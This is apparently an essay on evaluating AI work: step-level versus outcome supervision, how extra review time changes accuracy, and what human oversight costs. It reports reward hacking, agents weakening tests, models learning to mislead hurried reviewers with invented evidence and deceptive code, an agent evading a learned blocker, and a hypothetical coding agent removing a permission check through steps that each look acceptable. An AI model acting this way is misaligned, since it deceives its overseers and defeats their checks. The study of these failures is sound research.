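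The step-scoring model already made mistakes without that pressure. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the bags end up the same. The solution counted five ways out of 30 possibilities, one per colour, which gives 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either one, so there are ten ways and the chance is 1/3. The model accepted the wrong count, as a hurried person might.

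### Labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without a human labeller. A language model finishes each partial solution several times, and the method checks how many of the endings reach the known answer. A step counts as good if at least one does, while a finer label uses the share that do. On the class-average problem, most continuations from the second line would probably reach 84, and few from the third line would.

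The automatic labels were right at most 86% of the time when the team checked them against their own verdicts on 160 steps. Adding more continuations made the simple version worse, because with enough attempts, one may reach the right answer despite a bad step. The method also uses a lot of computing. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 completions, though Wang and colleagues say this is still much cheaper than paying people.

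Reinforcement learning with these step scores raised one small model's accuracy on the MATH problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for training with an outcome-based reward model. The automatic labels also worked better than PRM800K's human labels for choosing among solutions to the same problems. However, the comparison favoured the automatic labels, because there were four times as many of them and the human labels were on solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test. This illustrates how much less useful a label is when it was made for a different policy from the one in use.

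An automatic label of this kind estimates whether a step leads to a right answer, not whether the step itself is right, so it is outcome supervision spread over the steps. The two usually coincide in maths, but they can differ greatly for a coding agent. If the agent weakens a test, more of its continuations will pass, and the method will label the weakening as a good step. MONA's designers saw the same problem when they let approval depend on results.

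*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language. These labels apply to the step itself, but they exist only where someone can translate the work into a form that a proof checker can read.

### The turn to final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model to reason without step labels. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each question and earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Programs checked both, and nobody judged the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team suspected that teaching the model human patterns of reasoning would have limited what it discovered.

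DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models and reported them among its unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to decide whether a step was correct, since labels from models might be poor and labeling by people would not scale. Once a model supplied the scores, the policy learned to exploit it, so the team would have had to keep retraining that model. The team added that these failures do not prove the approach cannot work.

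The policy can even exploit the boundaries between steps. *Logs of PURE*, a set of published training records, describes a model trained on step scores under a rule that happened to favour answers with fewer steps. The model ended up writing each answer as a single, extremely long step. Adding up step scores can also favour a flawed solution. A solution with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 totals 8.2, while a flawless five-step solution at 0.95 per step totals 4.75. *Stop Summation* (2025), the paper on the same project, argues for using the lowest score instead, which would give the first solution 0.1 and the second 0.95.

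DeepSeek's first model mixed languages and was hard to read because its training ignored the reasoning. The company later added a reward for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered performance. For general requests without checkable answers, such as writing, DeepSeek still used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

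### Agent work in 2026

Long tasks have since revived interest in step labels. If an agent takes 200 actions and receives one score at the end, the score gives very little information about any one action. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls step-level supervision and credit assignment the central technical problem in training them.

But an agent's actions seldom have a right answer. Opening a file, searching the web or rewriting a function may be sensible or a waste of time, depending on what follows. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore have to estimate an action's correctness from eventual outcomes. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the method Wang and colleagues used for maths is unreliable even on simple agent tasks and infeasible on long, complex ones. Eight continuations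 from each of 200 actions would mean 1,600 further runs of the agent for one task, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone and tried again.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) judges each action by what happens immediately afterwards, such as a user's reply. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide which partial attempts get more computing, and still bases the reward on the outcome. This limits the damage from a bad score, because the policy gains little reward from exploiting the step judge's mistakes. Long-form writing is also hard to judge in steps, because a paragraph can be good in many different ways. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) therefore scores segments for quality instead of correctness, and identifies segment size as a central difficulty.

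For these kinds of work, the step labels would have to come from people's judgement or from models that imitate it. A person can often judge whether an action was reasonable given what the agent knew, even when nobody can verify that it was correct.

### When every step looks acceptable

Suppose the coding agent speeds up the export function in three separate changes. First it moves the permission check into a helper function, which makes the code tidier. Then it adds a faster route to the data that does not use the helper. Finally it deletes the helper, because nothing calls it any more. A reviewer who sees each change alone could reasonably approve all three, and the export function would then give data to anyone who asks. This is an example of the composition problem, in which sound verdicts on the parts do not add up to a sound verdict on the whole. A reviewer who compares the code before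 and after all three changes has a much better chance of noticing that the check has gone.

Judging work step by step can miss omissions, because there is no step to mark as wrong. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) gives the example of a doctor's note on a neck strain that leaves an MRI scan out of the treatment plan. A judge that checked only the sentences in the note would miss this. The paper's system catches it because it also scores each medical problem for completeness.

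A solution can also fail because its steps are reasonable but don't lead anywhere. At first, Lightman and colleagues had labellers build solutions one step at a time by choosing among suggestions. This often produced long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress, so the team switched to labelling solutions that the model had already finished. Uesato and colleagues had a related problem when they used reward models to pick the best next step instead of the best whole solution. Errors rose by one to three percentage points. Often all 96 suggestions for the next step contained the same mistake, whereas complete solutions varied more.

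Small errors in judgement also accumulate. If a reviewer is right about 99% of steps and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging every step of a 100-step task correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, the reviewer's accuracy may fall below 99% as they tire. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue among the characteristic problems of systems that keep asking a person for permission.

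Smaller units also take more time in total, because the reviewer has to recall the context for every verdict. Suppose the one-hour review of the export function is split into 30 verdicts on single actions. If each takes one minute to judge and two minutes to remember what the agent was doing and why, the review takes 90 minutes. Judging all the actions in one sitting avoids most of the time spent remembering, but it is close to reviewing the whole change.

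### How large the unit should be

These difficulties are reasons to judge larger units of work, and people usually care about the result anyway. Uesato and colleagues accept judging by the result where a reliable and complete measure of it exists. For example, a program can score the layout of a computer chip on power use and area. Judging each placement decision would require detailed expertise in chip design, and might rule out good layouts that no expert understands, much as a MONA overseer might have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

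Advocates of process supervision reply that most measures of results are incomplete, and that rewarding results gives an AI a reason to interfere with the measure. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. It might gradually influence people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers could penalise such behaviour, but only in the cases they noticed. Judging each action on its own, as MONA does, removes the reward for such influence.

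Neither of the founding experiments tested this argument, because an AI solving school maths problems has no opportunity to influence its graders. The better evidence comes from MONA's experiments, which used small artificial tasks. The argument requires that the reward for a unit of work not depend on what happens later, but it doesn't determine how small the unit must be. MONA's designers favour the largest unit that overseers can judge accurately. For the export function, that unit is probably the whole change, with separate verdicts only on actions that could do damage while the agent is working.

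When a task is too large for one accurate verdict, a developer can judge both the individual steps and the whole. *BioPRM* (2026), a system for checking laboratory protocols, gives a verdict on each step and a separate one on the protocol. If the developer uses the overall verdict to reward every earlier step, the agent again has an incentive to set up a high score. The developer can avoid this by using that verdict only to measure the system or to decide whether the work goes ahead. But the incentive also returns if the developer later trains the agent to imitate work that passed, because the agent then copies any hidden setup step that helped the work pass.

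## How much better a verdict gets with more time

After choosing what to judge, whether a single command or a whole code change, a developer decides how long the reviewer gets. An hour is worth paying for only if it leads to a better verdict than a minute would. The most direct way to find out is to ask the same people the same questions several times, giving them more time at each stage.

### The same question at three speeds

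Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) had to collect their own data for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, because existing collections of film reviews, scores for academic papers and court verdicts contain slow judgments but no quick judgments by the same people, and no record of how long anyone took. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, using two tasks.

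One task was Fermi estimation, working out a rough quantity from general knowledge. For example, people judged whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and they could not look anything up. Each person entered a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it twice, first up to 75 seconds from the start and then up to 255. In the other task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, with professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard. They could search the web, and the limits were 30 seconds, two minutes and eight minutes from the start.

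Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. They measured accuracy by squared error, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25.

An earlier pilot with paid online workers gives the gain in percentages. It used four stages, ending at 320 seconds for the Fermi questions and 540 seconds for the political ones. The slides by Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, give these accuracies:

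| Task | Base rate | Mean of the quickest judgments | Mean of the slowest judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi estimates | 51% | 59% (5 seconds) | 79% (up to 320 seconds) |
| Political claims | 52% | 56% (20 seconds) | 65% (up to 540 seconds) |

Five minutes of mental arithmetic added 20 percentage points, while nine minutes of web research added only 9. On the political claims, even the most accurate fifth of people stopped improving after about 200 seconds. Most people thought for much less time than the limits allowed.

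In the pilot, reviewers' confidence on the political claims grew faster than their accuracy. With more time they were right more often, but their squared error tended to rise. To see how this can happen, suppose someone answers every political question with 90% confidence and is right 65% of the time. Their average squared error is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. A developer who relied on the reviewers' stated confidence would have had less accurate estimates after giving them the extra minutes.

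*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (2020) reports an experiment with 1,706 people on standard problems in judgment and decision-making. People clearly did worse when made to answer fast, but the evidence that they did slightly better when made to think slowly was equivocal. Together with the pilot, this suggests that the first minute or so of thought matters a great deal, and that later minutes help mainly when the reviewer has something useful to do with them.

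### Predicting the slow judgment from the fast one

Evans and colleagues wanted slow judgments as training data, but if finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, collecting millions of such verdicts is impractical. They hoped an algorithm could learn from many fast judgments and a few slow ones to predict what a particular person would conclude after deliberating.

To simulate a small budget, the researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithm. In the harshest version, it saw slow judgments for only about 3% of the person-question pairs. One of the two best methods pooled everybody's answers to a question and tracked how they shifted over time. On the Fermi questions, always predicting 50% gave a squared error of 0.138. The pooling method reduced this to 0.098 with all the slow judgments and to 0.114 with 3% of them, so it kept about 60% of the improvement.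 On the political claims, the error fell only from 0.137 to 0.123 even with all the data.

The pooling method ignored the question's content and who was answering. It therefore could not predict the verdict on a question that no one had yet judged, which is the main thing a reward model has to do.

The team called the dataset problematic for three reasons. Fast and slow judgments were too similar, so the team recommended tasks that need more research and reward each extra bit of work. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made differences in skill hard to separate from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may have been equally good. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so an algorithm had little chance of learning what makes a question hard.

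Because the fast and slow judgments were similar, the study is also limited as evidence about hour-long reviews. Someone can often settle a Fermi question in four minutes or make a decent guess in 15 seconds, but a reviewer may need most of an hour to find the deleted permission check, which is almost invisible at first glance.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Reviews of real code show how much automatic tests can miss. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, uses such tests to decide whether an AI agent has fixed each problem. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not tell them who had written each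 change.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68%, which METR treated as the best achievable score, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

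Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that broke the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke another part of the program or did not fix the original problem. *METR Research Update* describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of 18 larger tasks, where agents often wrote code that worked but needed more tests, tidier formatting or better quality before anyone could use it.

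The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study compared people's verdicts with test results, not long reviews with short ones. The original human fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the study provides little evidence about how much an extra hour of review helps on a large change.

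Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark that one of its models had often failed. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. METR's maintainers checked 27 problems for wrongful rejections and found one in only a single problem. OpenAI probably found more flaws because it chose problems that models kept failing.

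Three software experts independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. In the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they had a record of 64 attempts at it by a capable model. The model's repeated failures showed them where to look, whereas the first reviewers had to work that out themselves.

### Two research papers and the people who knew the answer

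AI research has no test suite for whether a paper is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used some of the most qualified reviewers available. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

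The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A check of the engineering alone would have been favourable, because the agents had run hundreds of experiments, fixed their own computing problems and supplied code that reproduced every result. The faults were in the reasoning. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. The other paper's reviewer found that its data were hand-picked and that one of its measures was possibly circular.

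AI reviewers had already noticed many of the same faults, but the human experts were better at identifying which ones were serious enough to reject the paper. The agents could ask a separate copy of the model for reviews, and it never recommended acceptance. One of its reviews made nearly the same point as Nguyen, that six failed statistics do not show that nothing works. But it listed such objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A more lenient outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

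Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers might have been biased, since they knew an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approach to the question. Their specific objections are still convincing, because a reader who has never seen the original papers can follow why a handful of failures does not prove a general claim. Each review took days and required an expert in the exact topic, which is why the study covers only two papers.

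### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer with little time is easy to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge answers about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training barely improved the models' correctness, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on the text questions in one version of the experiment and by 18 on the programs. The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests a hurried person would try.

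These were small models from several generations ago, so the exact figures matter less now than how the training produced the effect. Wen and colleagues did not test whether the same people would have caught the errors with an hour each. Labels from people with unlimited time don't seem to prevent the problem on their own. In one version of the text task, the reward model was trained on such labels, and the policy still became better at misleading people who had three minutes.

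Five minutes can also be too short for an expert. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and according to Ríos (2025), its reviewers were told to spend at most five minutes checking the reasoning behind each answer. The research company FutureHouse later examined 321 of the chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers. According to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

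Experts still make mistakes when they have much longer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each with a specialist's solution. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several calculations wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions, and the model's answer was right in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

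A larger audit found the same problem in six established physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists traced 308 apparent errors by AI models to their source. They blamed the question or the official solution for 194, the grading for 95 and the model for only 19. One grader had given no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the official solution was √6*P*/18, which is the same number. For four of the benchmarks, the audit covered only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, and flawed questions are bound to be common among those.

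As a model improves, a larger share of a reviewer's rejections are mistakes, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 6% of correct answers and catches every incorrect one. If a model is right on 600 of 1,000 problems, the reviewer rejects 36 correct answers and 400 incorrect ones, so about 8% of the rejections are mistakes. If a better model is right on 980, the reviewer rejects 59 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, so about three-quarters of the rejections are mistakes. Training the better model on those rejections would mostly penalize correct answers.

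Disagreement between reviewers also indicates how reliable they are. In 2014 and again in 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. For example, if each committee accepted 24 of 100 papers and 12 of those were the same, they would disagree on 24 papers, and each would reject half of what the other accepted. Conference reviewers often have only a few hours and may not be specialists in the topic. The GDPval experts, who took over an hour per comparison, still disagreed 29% of the time.

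### Which errors more time can cure

Reviewers make mistakes because they lack time, expertise or information, because they are biased, or because they want different things. Extra hours reliably help only when the problem is a lack of time.

Suppose every ten minutes of searching gives a reviewer a 30% chance of finding a fault such as the missing permission check. The chance of finding it within *n* ten-minute periods is

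*1 − 0.7ⁿ*

which is 88% after one hour and 99% after two. Now suppose that one fault in five is of a kind this reviewer would not recognise even when looking straight at it. The chance becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), or 71% after one hour and 79% after two. The second hour adds only 8 percentage points, and no number of hours takes the reviewer past 80%.

Some of that remaining fifth may be due to a lack of expertise. A reviewer who does not know how the company handles permissions can sometimes make up for it by taking time to learn, but this is often inefficient. Chandra and colleagues say that a calculation a leading specialist could finish in a day would take experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. In the pilot with Fermi questions, squared error fell with time only for the people who were already more accurate. When a reviewer would need weeks to learn the subject, it makes more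 sense to find someone who knows it, even at a higher hourly rate.

Thinking longer doesn't help when information is missing, because even an expert cannot deduce it. One physics question in the audit by Ansari and colleagues asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but did not specify which of two common conventions it used, and the answers differ by a factor of four. A physicist could study the question for a week without learning which convention its author meant, but could find out in a minute by asking. Reviewers of AI work face a similar difficulty, called the informed oversight problem, when the agent knows something relevant that they do not. An extra hour helps if they can spend it reading the agent's log, running its code or asking the customer what the export is for, but probably not if they spend it rereading the same five files.

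More time doesn't necessarily remove bias. A researcher who prefers their own method may spend days finding real but minor faults in somebody else's, and a reviewer who sees an AI's opinion first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. The political questions in the pilot show that people's confidence can grow faster than their accuracy. Hiding who wrote the work, as METR did, removes one source of bias. Additional reviewers who haven't seen the first verdict may catch other biases, but not those that all the reviewers share.

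Reviewers can also agree on every fact and still give different verdicts. METR's maintainers judged the already merged human changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, yet accepted only 68% of them. METR attributes this partly to personal judgment about the last details. One maintainer may accept a clumsy but correct fix that another would send back. More review time will not settle whether clumsiness matters, so the project has to decide that by writing down a standard or choosing whose verdict counts.

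## What careful evaluation costs

A developer who gives reviewers an extra hour pays for that hour again on every decision they judge. For training, the total is

*cost = t × N × p × R*

where *t* is the time per verdict, *N* is the number of verdicts in one training run, *p* is the price of an hour and *R* is the number of runs that need fresh labels.

In the running example, a careful review of one code change takes an hour and costs 100 dollars. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 such verdicts, a figure from the researchers Ye and Benton. The reviews take 100,000 hours, or 50 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, and cost 10 million dollars. If the developer trains five versions of the agent and cannot reuse any labels, the reviews cost 50 million dollars.

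The time per verdict varies enormously. The table gives the cost of 100,000 verdicts of different kinds, all at 100 dollars an hour.

| Verdict | Time for one | Working years for 100,000 | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame of a video game | 0.8 seconds | 0.01 | $2,200 |
| A glance at a code change | 10 seconds | 0.14 | $28,000 |
| A careful review of a code change | 1 hour | 50 | $10 million |
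| A GDPval comparison | 109 minutes | 91 | $18 million |
| A PaperBench attempt | 35 hours | 1,750 | $350 million |

The 109 minutes is the average time GDPval's experts took to grade a task for the first time, so later comparisons on the same task were probably quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that such a review costs 86 dollars, less than half of what the table's hourly price implies. They used median wages, which they say probably underestimate the market price of people with so much experience. The PaperBench row assumes five minutes for each item in the grading rubric.

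At this depth, even measurement takes a lot of expert time. GDPval's experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per AI model. At an hour each, that is almost one working year of expert time per model, and nearly seven years for the seven models in the study.

### Four hours of Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, calculated the cost of human oversight from their own experiment. They wanted an AI agent to learn an Atari video game without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one the overseer would not accept even at the start of training. An agent that learns by ordinary trial and error can't do this, because it has to try a harmful action before it can learn to avoid it.

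A person therefore watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about four hours, a small neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer only had to recognize when one of these events was about to happen, which took no skill at playing the games.

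With the Blocker in place, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not stop. Dying at the right moment in that game lets a player repeat the easy first level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, an agent under an early version of the Blocker learned to do this by running along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the Coyote, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

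Saunders and colleagues break the human time *C* into three parts:

*C = t × ρ × K*

Here *t* is the time per label, *ρ* is the number of observations the person sees per catastrophe, and *K* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 frames, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

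The total was this low because a new agent often causes catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and catastrophes had become about 600 times rarer, at roughly one in 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. At 100 dollars an hour, the cost would have risen from about 440 dollars to 267,000.

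Some catastrophes are rare because they happen in places the agent seldom reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges in it. Overseeing that many frames would take a person at least a year. Faster labelling can help only a little, because people need more than a tenth of a second to react.

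The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose a developer wants 120 examples of changes that remove a security check, and each review takes an hour. If one change in 20 has this fault, reviewers need 2,400 hours and 240,000 dollars. If a better agent produces the fault once in 2,000 changes, they need 240,000 hours and 24 million dollars. Improving the agent makes its remaining faults more expensive to find. Saunders and colleagues point out that agents that learn faster can require more human time for this reason. They suggest deliberately searching for catastrophes, for example with an agent that has practised causing them in a simulation.

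Oversight also had to continue after the agent learned the rule. When the researchers penalised agents for catastrophes without blocking the actions that caused them, the agents never completely stopped causing them. In Pong this was because the agent kept forgetting the rule. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between about one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker could keep running at almost no cost, but a person would have had to keep watching for the rest of the training.

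### Labels that go out of date

The Pong Blocker still blocked every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. They only had to collect those labels once. But Pong has few possible moves and the rule was simple, while most AI work is much more varied.

In the Arbital essay *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explained why human ratings of a model's outputs are hard to reuse. In image recognition, the correct label for a photograph is the same for every model, so developers can label a set of pictures once and train many models on them. Ratings of answers don't carry over in this way, because a question has so many possible answers that a new model, or a later version of the same one, will mostly give answers that nobody has rated. A system that interacts with people also changes the situations it encounters.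 For example, users may learn what kinds of mistakes a question-answering system makes and start giving it very explicit instructions, which people rarely give each other.

A developer could avoid this by paying people to write good answers, since those don't depend on the model. Christiano objects that this training treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless. The model has to answer as a person would, so it can't learn to outperform people on questions it finds easy. It also can't learn to give an acceptable but obviously incomplete answer when it can't produce a good one.

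Suppose an early version of the coding agent sometimes deletes the permission check, and reviewers mark it down until it stops. A later version keeps the check but speeds up the export by storing a copy of one customer's data, and sometimes sends that copy to another customer. The earlier 100,000 verdicts may contain no example of this fault, because the earlier agent never stored data this way. A reward model trained on those verdicts could easily give the new change a high score.

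Old labels are still worth something, because much of what makes code good is the same for every version of the agent. If a share *f* of the labels must be new in each run after the first, then *R* runs need

*N × (1 + f × (R − 1))*

labels in total. With 100,000 labels per run, five runs and half of the labels new each time, that is 300,000 labels. They cost 30 million dollars, compared with 50 million if every label has to be new. The right value of *f* depends on how much the agent's behaviour has changed, and a developer can only find that out by paying for some new labels.

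The form of the label affects how quickly it goes out of date. Christiano notes that developers would have to keep adjusting absolute scores as a system improves, since an answer that once deserved 9 out of 10 may look mediocre beside newer ones. Comparisons between two answers don't need this adjustment, although they still cover only the kinds of answer that people have compared.

### Too expensive or too difficult

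The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the main obstacle to judging AI actions will often be cost. He accepts that some actions could be so subtle that understanding one would cost more than the AI project's entire budget. For these, being unable to afford an evaluation has the same practical effect as being unable to understand the action.

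But he expects much of the danger to come from early transformative AI systems, which may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a company could spend its whole budget investigating one harmful action by such a system and still not understand the action. No company will do that, because its budget also has to cover a great many other actions. So a fault can go unnoticed even though several people at the company could have found it.

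An oversight budget of ten million dollars spread over 100,000 code changes allows 100 dollars per decision, which pays for one hour of review. Spread over 10 million changes, it allows one dollar, or 36 seconds, which is barely enough time to open all five files in the export change.

For training, a developer can also choose how many decisions to label. The same 10 million dollars buys 36 million ten-second glances, 100,000 one-hour reviews, or 2,500 investigations of 40 hours each. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, developers of future systems might do best with far fewer and far more expensive labels than they use now, and he calls for research on this trade-off. A reader replied with a study in which larger reinforcement learning models needed less data, though its agents were learning alongside other agents. If the pattern holds more generally, careful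 evaluation will become more practical as models grow. There may be a limit to this, because, as in the Pong calculation, a developer who wants examples of a rare fault has to pay for many reviews that don't find one.

Shlegeris expects that researchers can produce a few labels themselves, with difficulty. He compares this to finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Researchers can find them, but each one takes a while, so they can't change a model and immediately test it on a fresh set.

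### More reviewers or faster reviews

A developer with enough money for every review may still have to wait too long for the verdicts. Suppose a training run has 100 rounds. In each round the agent makes 1,000 code changes, a reviewer spends an hour on each, and the training algorithm uses the verdicts to adjust the agent. With 100 reviewers, one round takes ten hours of reviewing and the whole run takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. With 1,000 reviewers, the run takes two and a half weeks. The reviewers' total pay is 10 million dollars in both cases.

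Hiring the extra 900 people increases throughput, the number of verdicts per week. Hiring another 9,000 wouldn't help, because each review still takes an hour and the next round can't start until the verdicts arrive. The remaining delay is latency, the time it takes to get one verdict. The developer can reduce it by splitting each change among several reviewers, but then each reviewer has to learn the context. The developer can also let training continue while the reviewers work, but then the agent learns from verdicts on an older version of itself.

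Latency is a bigger problem when an agent needs permission to act. If an agent asks for approval eight times during a task and each review takes 15 minutes, it spends two hours waiting, however many reviewers the company employs. Users may press for shorter or fewer reviews. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some settings an automatic system could block any unfamiliar action at once and leave a person to judge it later. The agent can do other work in the meantime, but it will lose some time whenever the system blocks a harmless action.

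### The price of an hour

Companies that train AI models now hire many of their reviewers from the professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters in October were advertising up to 400 dollars an hour for civil rights attorneys, 170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to 120 for software engineers. The running example's 100 dollars is within the range for a software engineer, but a company that needed lawyers could pay four times as much.

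Rates differ widely even within one field. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, collects advertisements from the recruiting platforms and compares their median rates for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median for work in law, medicine and finance was 300 dollars an hour on the highest-paying platform and 24 on the lowest. Some of this gap presumably reflects different tasks and qualifications, but a budget based on the lowest advertised rate could still be too small by a factor of 12.

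AI companies also pay more than the reviewer receives, because the platform takes a share. Mercor, one of the largest platforms, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. At that rate, an AI company would pay about 150 dollars an hour for a reviewer who earns 100, and the 100,000 reviews would cost 15 million dollars.

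Mercor took in 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build large general-purpose models. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its competitor Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly 1 billion dollars in annualised revenue from AI training, up from 550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

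There are no good statistics for the whole industry. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, cites rough estimates by investors and insiders that AI companies spent over 10 billion dollars on training data that year, and that about five companies accounted for most of it. That money also paid people to write tasks and example answers, and the estimates don't show how much was spent on verdicts or what share of those were careful.

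The 10 million dollars is a thousandth of the estimated spending for 2025, and Mercor pays its contractors that much in two and a half days. A leading AI company could afford 100,000 careful reviews for an important training run, if it could find enough qualified people. A university group or a small company probably could not afford them. Even a leading company could not afford the same scrutiny for everything its systems do once people are using them.

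### When writing is cheaper than reviewing

An AI system can do a piece of work in minutes, but the person responsible for it still has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much of the time saved is left after checking. In their simplest scenario, an expert has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

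*m + v + (1 − w) × h*

where *m* is the model's time, *v* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and *h* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone.

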